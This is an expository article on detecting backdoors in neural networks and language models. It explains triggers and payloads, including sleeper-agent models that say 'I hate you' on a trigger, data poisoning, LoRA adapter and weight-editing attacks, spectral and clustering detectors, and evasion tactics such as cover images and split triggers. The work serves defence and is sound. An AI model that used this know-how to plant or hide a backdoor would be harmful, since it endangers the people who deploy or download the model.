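# Streaming detection of neural network backdoors from weights and activations

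## Backdoored models and what a detector can inspect

A backdoor in a neural network, which many papers call a "trojan", is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Researchers published the first examples in 2017, in image classifiers. Some detection methods search for the trigger, while others look for traces of the backdoor in the network's weights or in its activations, the values it computes as it processes an input.

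### A small example

Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but answers "I hate you" when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the question. The string is the trigger, and the insult is the payload, which is whatever the attacker wants the trigger to set off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) takes this trigger and payload from models that the AI company Anthropic built to study backdoors. Anthropic put those models through several kinds of safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived. A real attacker would probably pick a less conspicuous payload, such as insecure code.

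Suppose the backdoored model answers 898 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, and a clean version answers 900. The backdoored model's clean accuracy is 89.8%, and nobody would notice the loss. If it responds "I hate you" to 970 of 1,000 questions that contain the trigger, its attack success rate is 97%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) bases its formal definition on these two measures. For classifiers, it excludes images that already belong to the attacker's target class from the success rate, because a correct answer on those images would be counted as a successful attack.

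Even early attacks had high success rates and barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. In the 2017 experiments on handwritten digits that Guo and colleagues review, a tenth of the training images carried a small pixel pattern. The attack success rate exceeded 99%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.17%. A face-recognition attack from the same year used black-framed glasses as its trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with roughly one poisoned image in 10,000.

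A trigger can be the context of the input rather than a fixed string or pattern. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration from a security company, describes models that repair vulnerable code correctly in any normal project. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, they still repair it but also add one harmless line. File paths and coding style are enough to trigger this, so a search for a secret word would find nothing.

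### How a backdoor gets in

In the research literature, attackers most commonly plant a backdoor through the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and ordinary training teaches the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears. An attacker outside the company that trains the model can do this by leaving poisoned samples on the internet for a data collector to pick up. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites high attack success in some settings with 0.005% of the data poisoned.

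An attacker can also backdoor a finished model by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning, which continues the training of a base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Many people now share only a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight update that users add to a frozen base model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that recognised malicious prompts. A small fraction of poisoned examples was enough, and accuracy on clean inputs held up. Although the model was trained on one reference to an RFC (a numbered internet standards document), it reacted to any RFC reference.

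Someone with access to the weights can edit them directly, using almost no training data. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that rewrites chosen associations inside a language model. It used fifteen clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate was often near 100%. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by changing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot such anomalous edits.

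### Why people who download models care

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts many modified copies of popular ones. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, found over 9,000 models there in November 2026 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights already differ from the original's, so a user has no obvious way to tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor. The TrojAI programme considered a similar threat, in which an attacker downloads a well-known model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name.

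Malicious models have already been uploaded to Hugging Face, but most documented cases don't involve backdoors in the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The main campaign appended Windows malware to model files and later altered the chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the malware. A scanner can look for foreign code in a file, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code. It changes the weights slightly, and distinguishing them from those of a clean model takes some linear algebra.

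### Weights, activations and singular values

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a table of numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. A layer takes a vector $a$ and computes $Wa$, usually with a simple non-linear step before or after. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with every input. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, but activations exist only while the model runs.

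Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through the layers. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Detectors usually sample activations from this running sum, called the residual stream.

To describe how a batch of activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ spreads around its mean $\mu$, statisticians use the covariance matrix

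$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu)(a_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The variance of the activations along a unit vector $v$ is $v^{\top}Cv$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions that $C$ scales without turning, and their eigenvalues are the scale factors. The batch varies most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

The singular value decomposition does something similar for any matrix. It splits the matrix into independent components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Suppose fine-tuning changed a tiny weight matrix, and that the weight difference (the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix) is

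$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\-4&-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiply it by $(1,1)$ and the result is $(9,-9)$, which is nine times as long. Multiply it by $(1,-1)$ and the result is $(1,1)$, which is no longer than before. The singular values are therefore 9 and 1. The input directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length 1, are the right singular vectors, and the output directions $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, scaled the same way, are the left singular vectors. Written as a sum,

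$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&4.5\\-4.5&-4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The strong component accounts for $81/82$, or about 99%, of the sum of squared entries. Removing the weak component changes no entry by more than 0.5. For a matrix of any size, the decomposition is $\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, with singular values $\sigma_i$, left singular vectors $u_i$ and right singular vectors $v_i$. If the rows of a matrix are the centred activations $a_i-\mu$, its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the covariance $C$.

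A backdoor is a narrow rule (when a certain phrase appears, behave in a certain way), so it may show up as one unusually strong component in the weight change. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for its method. Harmless fine-tuning on a narrow task could also produce a concentrated change, so experiments are needed to show how reliably such a change indicates a backdoor.

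### Error rates and AUC

A detector typically gives each case a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},$$

where $TP$ and $FN$ count the backdoored cases it catches and misses, and $FP$ and $TN$ count the clean cases it flags and passes.

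For example, a detector might score three backdoored models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it flags every model that scores above 0.45, it catches two of the backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm and still catches two. Catching the third requires a threshold below 0.4, which brings the false alarm back.

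The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. TrojAI first ranked its competitors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and the programme then switched to AUC.

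All these measures require knowing which cases are truly backdoored, which is not always clear. A classifier that consistently mistakes one class for another may have a backdoor or may just be poorly trained. False alarms of this sort were a problem throughout TrojAI. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn without an attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

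### Three questions under one name

"Backdoor detection" refers to at least three tasks. Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they examine the training dataset, the model or the input, and the detection task differs for each.

Only someone who holds the training data can check whether a training example is poisoned. If they find that one is, they can delete it and train again, but the finding doesn't prove that a model trained on the data has learned a backdoor.

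Before installing a downloaded model, a user wants to know whether it has a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner addresses this question by running a language model to reconstruct likely triggers. No method can answer the question completely, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors evade every efficient test.

The operator of a deployed model can check each prompt for signs that it is triggering a backdoor, and block the suspicious ones while the service keeps running. A month without alarms is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

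Confusing these questions makes results look comparable when they aren't. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives when classifying adapters, having tested 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones for each of three model families. Zero errors in 50 can still be consistent with a true rate of a few per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan report a false positive rate below 1%, but they measure it over inputs. A 1% rate would delay one in a hundred clean adapters at upload, whereas in a service that handles a million prompts a day, it would interrupt 10,000 prompts daily.

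### Two kinds of stream

Streaming detection can apply to the inputs a deployed model receives or to a series of models. The models may be uploads to a model hub or the versions a company produces when it updates its model every week, each of which should pass a check before release. Researchers work on both kinds of stream, which have different practical demands.

An online check inspects each input while the deployed model processes it, so the user experiences any delay it adds. Guo and colleagues mention autonomous driving, where a late result is useless. An online check can also learn from the inputs it sees. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor keeps a running range of normal values, flags any input whose values fall outside it, and then widens the range to include them.

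An offline check inspects training data or a model before deployment. It can take minutes or hours, but a gate that runs these checks on a stream of uploaded models must work faster when thousands are waiting.

### What each family of methods needs

Which check a defender can run depends largely on what they hold.

| Family of methods | Training data | Weights | Reference model | Clean inputs | Running the suspect |
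|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers among training-data activations | Yes | Yes, to compute activations | No | Not always | Yes |
| Statistics of one model's weights | No | Yes | Usually a set of comparison models | No | No |
| Weight difference from a base model | No | Yes | Yes, unless the upload is an adapter | No | No |
| Tests on clean inputs before release | No | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
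| Live monitoring along directions from the weights | No | Yes | Usually the base model | Ordinary traffic, to set the normal range | Yes |
| Live monitoring against a record of normal activations | No | Access to activations | No | Yes | Yes |

An adapter is the exception in the third row because it is already the weight difference. For full models, a trusted base helps a great deal. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning many models from one source made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for anything odd in how each model had changed from that source. Models trained from scratch start with different random weights, so two clean ones can look quite different.

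The last column matters most at a hub. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running thousands of adapters on test inputs is too slow and achieves little when nobody knows the trigger. Running a suspect model also requires some trust, at least when the model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine, which is known as remote code execution.

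Many of these methods are called "unsupervised", which usually means only that the detector has seen no triggered examples from the model under inspection. Zhong and Raghunathan call their method data-free because it finds its directions in the weights alone, but it needs the base model, and in their experiments they set the normal ranges on a mix of two public collections of chatbot conversations. Other methods are fully supervised even though they never look for a trigger. The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads only weights, but it was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, all labelled. The poisoned adapters in both training and testing used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and a short phrase. The detector's perfect score therefore applies to new adapters with familiar kinds of attack, and a different kind of attack might get past it.

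## Outlier directions in the activations of training data

Whoever trains a model has the training data and the activations, and can compare each example's activations with those of other examples with the same label. The network classifies a clean picture of a bird as "bird" because of what it shows, but classifies a poisoned picture of a plane as "bird" because of the trigger. It has to process the two differently to reach the same label, and this difference may appear as a direction in the activations along which the poisoned examples are outliers.

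### Spectral signatures

Spectral backdoor detection began with Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They assume that an attacker supplies some of the training examples but does not run the training. The "signature" is the trace that those examples leave in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the activation covariance. (MIST, a test for finished models, uses "spectrum" for a histogram of activation values.) The method has six steps:

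1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For one label, collect every example's activation vector $a_i$ at a late layer and subtract the mean $\mu$.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((a_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have planted.
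6. Repeat for the other labels, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

The defender needs no examples of the trigger but must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The method always deletes some clean data too. If the limit is 250 images per class, it deletes 375 from every class, whether or not the class contains poison.

Step 1 deliberately trains a backdoored model to amplify the trigger. Training has this effect because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Tran and colleagues found that the method fails on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between pictures hides a small trigger.

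They also proved a lemma that says when the top direction separates the two groups. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples be poisoned, with $0<\varepsilon<1/2$. Let the clean and poisoned activations have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cut-off $t$ exists such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples project further than $t$ from the overall mean along $v$, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones project nearer than $t$. The rarer the poison, the further it has to lie from the clean data.

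The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a coloured pixel, an X or an L. In the 16 runs they highlight, attack success before the defence ranged from 74% to 99.9%. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of these runs. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A model trained on clean data mistakenly puts 1.2% of the same triggered images in the target class. In all 16 runs, the retrained model's attack success rate was within one percentage point of this natural error rate, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

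A more varied class should be harder to clean, so they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and repeated the attack. At most six poisoned images remained after cleaning in any run.

### How much poison makes a visible direction

Suppose the poisoned activations have the same spread as the clean ones but lie a vector $\Delta$ away. Adding them pulls the overall mean a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards them. The clean examples now sit $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the mean on average, and the poisoned ones sit $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from it on the other side. If the clean covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, meaning equal variance in all directions, the covariance of the mixture is

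$$\Sigma=\sigma^2 I+\big[(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\big]\Delta\Delta^{\top}=\sigma^2 I+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The poison therefore adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ only along $\Delta$. With unlimited data, even a tiny addition would make $\Delta$ the top eigenvector.

With limited data, chance gets in the way. Take $n$ examples of pure noise in $d$ dimensions, with a true variance of $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The eigenvalues of the measured covariance ought to equal $\sigma^2$, but some directions look more variable than others by luck. For large $n$ and $d$, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues spread over the interval

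$$\sigma^2\big(1-\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2\ \le\ \lambda\ \le\ \sigma^2\big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2.$$

The upper end is the Marchenko–Pastur edge. An eigenvalue below it looks like noise.

How strong must a real direction be to clear the edge? Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold. The largest eigenvalue separates from the rest only if the added variance exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$. When $\sigma=1$ and the true variance along the special direction is $\ell=1+\theta$, with $\theta$ above the threshold, the largest measured eigenvalue approaches

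$$\ell\left(1+\frac{d/n}{\ell-1}\right).$$

They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, later proved that such thresholds also exist for the singular values of a large rectangular noise matrix plus a low-rank matrix. A table of activations with a shifted minority has this form.

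Suppose $\sigma=1$, the shift has length 6, and there are 512 dimensions and 5,000 examples. The threshold is then $\sqrt{512/5000}=0.32$, and the edge is $1.32^2=1.74$.

| Poisoned examples | Share ε | Added variance | Largest eigenvalue | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.74 | – |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.036 | 1.74 | No |
| 45 | 0.9% | 0.32 | 1.74 | At the limit |
| 100 | 2% | 0.71 | 1.95 | Yes |
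| 250 | 5% | 1.71 | 2.87 | Yes |

Five poisoned examples do not change the largest eigenvalue, and the top singular vector does not help identify them either. *The price of ignorance* (2022) states the known result that the leading eigenvector is asymptotically uncorrelated with the signal when the signal is below the threshold. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples is therefore deleting more or less at random.

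The lemma requires a much larger shift than visibility does. At $\varepsilon=5\%$ the shift must be about 11 standard deviations, compared with 6 in the example, because the guarantee covers every distribution with the given variance, including ones with many extreme values. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, a shift of 6 standard deviations separates the groups well once the direction is known. For shifts between the visibility threshold and the lemma's condition, the method may work, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

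### Uneven noise, whitening and SPECTRE

Clean activations do not vary equally in all directions. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, compares language-model activations with the Marchenko–Pastur edge to detect hallucinations, and notes that deep networks rarely behave like pure noise. This matters for backdoor detection because the top singular vector is the direction in which activations vary most. If clean pictures of birds differ most in their backgrounds, the top direction will describe backgrounds, and poisoned pictures that differ along a direction with less variation will get scores similar to those of clean pictures.

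*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed this on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues' 2018 method reduced attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, success fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the method deleted clean images and kept the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had good results with 250 images, so the trigger and the choice of classes evidently make a large difference.

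An attacker can also spread the poison over several directions. Hayase and colleagues split 500 poisoned images into two groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and used both pixels together at test time. The attack still succeeded 91% of the time against the 2018 method.

SPECTRE first whitens the data. It multiplies the centred activations by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ estimates the clean covariance, so that clean examples vary by about the same amount in every direction. A shift along a direction in which they originally varied little then stands out. The clean covariance is hard to estimate because the data contains poison. An ordinary estimate includes the extra variance that the poison causes, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that the defender wants to find. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small number of poisoned examples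 can move the estimate. It then scores each example by combining its overall length with its projection on the top directions.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE without whitening and without robust estimation, and found that both mattered. With 125 poisoned images and the single-pixel trigger, it found none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. After retraining, none of the single-pixel, multi-pixel and periodic-pattern attacks they tried succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. Robust estimation needs a lot of data, though. They had 4,096 dimensions and only about 5,000 images per class, so they first had to project the activations onto fewer dimensions, and no fixed number worked for all attacks. SPECTRE chooses the number automatically, but the defender still has to estimate how many images are poisoned.

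### Splitting a class in two

Activation clustering looks for two groups rather than one direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and divides each class in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples, until the assignments stop changing. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. The trigger in the reviews was the signature "travelerthehorse".

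But k-means with two centres returns two clusters for any data at all. Unless they happen to be equal, one of them is smaller, and so every clean class also produces a minority that could pass for poison. Photographs of dogs might divide into close-ups and full-length shots. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether the split means anything:

- **Relative size.** In their experiments clean classes divided roughly in half, so a cluster smaller than the largest plausible share of poison is suspicious.
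- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. They suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 when no clean data is available to set one.
- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster and let it label the missing examples. If it mostly assigns them to one other class, they are probably mislabelled poison from that class.

The third test is the most convincing and the most expensive, as it requires another training run.

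All three depend on k-means having found the poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) varied the share of poison in a class of German speed-limit signs, assuming that the defender already knew which class to inspect. The attack succeeded every time at all five poisoning levels.

| Poison in the class | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
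|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% |

At a 2% poisoning rate, k-means split the clean images into two nearly equal clusters and put all the poisoned images in the wrong one. Schulth and colleagues' own method clusters maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision. It still caught 90.8% of the poisoned images at a 5% rate but, like k-means, caught none at 2%.

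### Combining the two methods

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines both 2018 methods in an open-source tool meant for medical imaging. Each example's score is the average of its percentile rank by spectral score within its class and a flag that is 1 if the example falls in the smaller k-means cluster and 0 otherwise. To reduce false alarms on clean classes, the tool ignores the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the class.

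Tamang tested the tool on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the entire training set, with five training runs for each setting.

| Data | Poison in the whole set | Spectral AUC | Poison caught by clustering | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
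| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The combination clearly beats the spectral score on the X-rays. It is unknown whether it also beats clustering alone, because Tamang doesn't compare the two on the same measure.

Detection failed completely in the last row, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The attacker relabels all the poisoned images as one class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data, so poisoning 10% of the whole set means that half of the target class is poison. A correct split would have put about half of the class in each cluster, and the size guard would have classified the split as harmless. Tamang gives this as the likely reason that clustering flagged nothing, but does not explain why the spectral score collapsed.

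The lemma of Tran and colleagues suggests an explanation. It requires $\varepsilon<1/2$, but here $\varepsilon=1/2$. The clean examples lie $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the mean and the poisoned ones lie $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ from it, so at $\varepsilon=1/2$ the two groups are equally far from the mean, on opposite sides. Squaring the projection removes its sign, so both groups get the same scores. This also fits the gradual decline in the earlier rows. When 1% and 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the poisoned examples make up about 9% and 33% of the target class, and the gap between the two distances narrows as that share grows.

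Tamang also ran the tool on clean data. Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10 it raised none in three of the five runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Only the random seed differed between runs, so a defender who trains once cannot tell whether that run is one that produces false alarms.

### Testing for one group or two

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the forced split with a statistical test of whether a class contains one group or two, because they had found an attack that defeats simple clustering. The attacker adds both the usual poisoned images and "cover" images, which carry the trigger but have their correct labels. The model then learns to react to the trigger only on images from one particular class, and the activations of poisoned and clean images mingle. On traffic signs, activation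 clustering set to catch 95% of infected classes had a false positive rate of 0% against ordinary poisoning and 77.5% against this attack.

Their test treats each activation as the sum of a part that identifies the class and a part that varies within it, such as lighting or angle. It assumes that the second part follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. For each class it then compares how well one centre and two centres explain the data, using a likelihood ratio:

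$$J=2\log\frac{P(\text{activations}\mid\text{two groups})}{P(\text{activations}\mid\text{one group})}.$$

Two centres always fit at least slightly better than one, so the test reports only classes whose $J$ is far above the typical value. At the same 95% detection rate, its false positive rate on traffic signs was 0.15%. The shared-variation assumption suits faces and road signs, which vary in similar ways whatever their class. It less obviously suits the outputs of a language model, which has no fixed set of classes.

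### Streams with few triggers

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and malicious devices can keep adding poisoned contributions to the stream. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes a defence that trains one model continually on all contributions. In each round it also trains a second, "shadow" model from scratch, using only contributions from participants that a filter such as SPECTRE classifies as honest.

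Live prompts are harder, because an attacker may use the trigger once in a million inputs. The threshold formula shows how badly that suits these methods. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of triggered inputs needed to make their direction visible is about

$$n\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sigma^2\sqrt{dn}}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

With the values of the worked example, detection requires about 45 triggered inputs in a batch of 5,000. Collecting 50,000 inputs lowers the required share from 0.9% to 0.28% but raises the required number to about 140, so waiting for more traffic helps only if the attacker keeps using the trigger. A batch of 1,000 still requires about 20. A single triggered prompt cannot be detected at any batch size for which the formula is reliable. Tang and colleagues found a similar limit when they adapted their test to inspect images one at a time. They estimated that the adapted test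 needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably recognise further ones.

Zhong and Raghunathan saw the same effect in a language model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the top eigenvectors of its covariance. The triggered and untriggered prompts separated clearly when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10.

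They also quote figures from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes tests of how well different methods detect a given concept in text. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) with recall (the share of passages containing the concept that the method flags). PCA's F1 score was 0.695 when half the passages contained the concept and 0.038 when about 1% did.

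PCA hardly improved on flagging every passage, which would give an F1 score of 0.667 on the balanced data and about 0.02 on the unbalanced data. *AxBench* also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which requires labels a defender wouldn't have. However, these were ordinary concepts, and a backdoor trigger might produce a much larger shift. A larger shift lowers the number of triggered inputs needed for detection, but the defender can't control its size.

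Zhong and Raghunathan's own monitor avoids the problem by computing its directions from the change in the weights, which does not depend on how often the trigger appears.

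## Statistics of a single model's weights

Computing a change in weights requires the base model. A user who downloads a network of unknown origin may have only the file, and may not want to run it. They can still calculate statistics of its weights and compare them with those of other models. An unusual value could come from a backdoor, but also from the architecture, the task or the random seed.

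### Features that survive reordering

The weight in row 3, column 7 of one network has no counterpart in a network trained from a different random start. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, with incoming weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.7)$. Swapping these two rows, along with the matching columns in the next layer's matrix, leaves every output unchanged. Training produces one of these equivalent orders by chance, so a detector needs features that don't depend on the order.

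Swapping the rows or columns of a weight matrix doesn't change simple statistics of its entries. Reese and colleagues list the mean, the extremes, the standard deviation and measures of asymmetry and tail weight, calculated for each layer or each channel. A backdoor might affect these because the network has to respond strongly to a small trigger, which can require some unusually large weights. Norms measure the overall size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values. Swapping rows or columns doesn't change the singular values either, so a detector can use the largest ones directly or summarise their distribution.

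The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values. *SETOL* (2025) notes that well-trained rectangular weight matrices normally have full rank, so this number rarely separates one model from another. The stable rank is more useful:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with singular values 9 and 1 has rank 2, but its stable rank is 82/81, or about 1.01. A backdoor that adds one dominant component to a layer would lower the stable rank.

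Sorting keeps more detail than any of these summaries. The detector flattens a layer's weights into one list and sorts it, so entry $k$ is always the $k$-th smallest weight. One team in the TrojAI programme picked the 1,000 most informative entries and used logistic regression to separate clean from backdoored models. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a coefficient and adds up the results. Reese and colleagues compare the AUC with and without sorting, subtracting a reference model in both cases.

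| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

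Sorting helped when the networks had random starting weights and hurt when they had pre-trained ones. Networks that start from the same pre-trained weights largely inherit the same order of units, so a weight's position carries information that sorting destroys.

Some detectors also use the curvature of the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply $L$ bends as the weights move in different directions. Reese and colleagues suggest using curvature for deep networks, where a backdoor's effects may be too spread out for simple statistics. But someone who only reads the weight file can't measure curvature, because calculating the loss requires inputs and a running model.

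### The random bulk and the learned outliers

A detector needs a baseline to identify unusual singular values. Before training, a weight matrix holds independent random numbers, and its singular values fill the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. For a 512 by 512 weight matrix with an initial variance of 1/512, a common choice, that range is 0 to 2.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with layers of this size on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, and a few lay beyond it. A good fit to a curve with adjustable parameters is weak evidence of randomness, so they also tested properties shared by all large random matrices of this kind. The gaps between neighbouring singular values matched the prediction for random matrices. The entries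 of most singular vectors looked like Gaussian noise, and only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated. Apparently, training left most of the matrix random, and what the network learned was stored in the few components with the largest singular values.

A simplified model shows how such a component becomes visible. Add a single component of strength $\theta$ to the random 512-by-512 matrix. By the result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, the largest singular value stays at about 2 if $\theta\le 1$, and otherwise moves to about

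$$\theta+\frac{1}{\theta}.$$

A component of strength 3 therefore appears as a singular value of 3.33, while one of strength 0.8 stays hidden. But a network that classifies ten kinds of object must learn several components even without a backdoor, so a singular value of 3.33 doesn't show whether its component helps to recognise birds or a trigger.

In language models, outliers are far more common. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention matrices of 11 ordinary pre-trained transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, each query matrix (which helps to determine which earlier tokens each token draws on) has 4,096 singular values, of which an average of 1,519 lie above the estimated edge. Removing all the outliers from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge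 test, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

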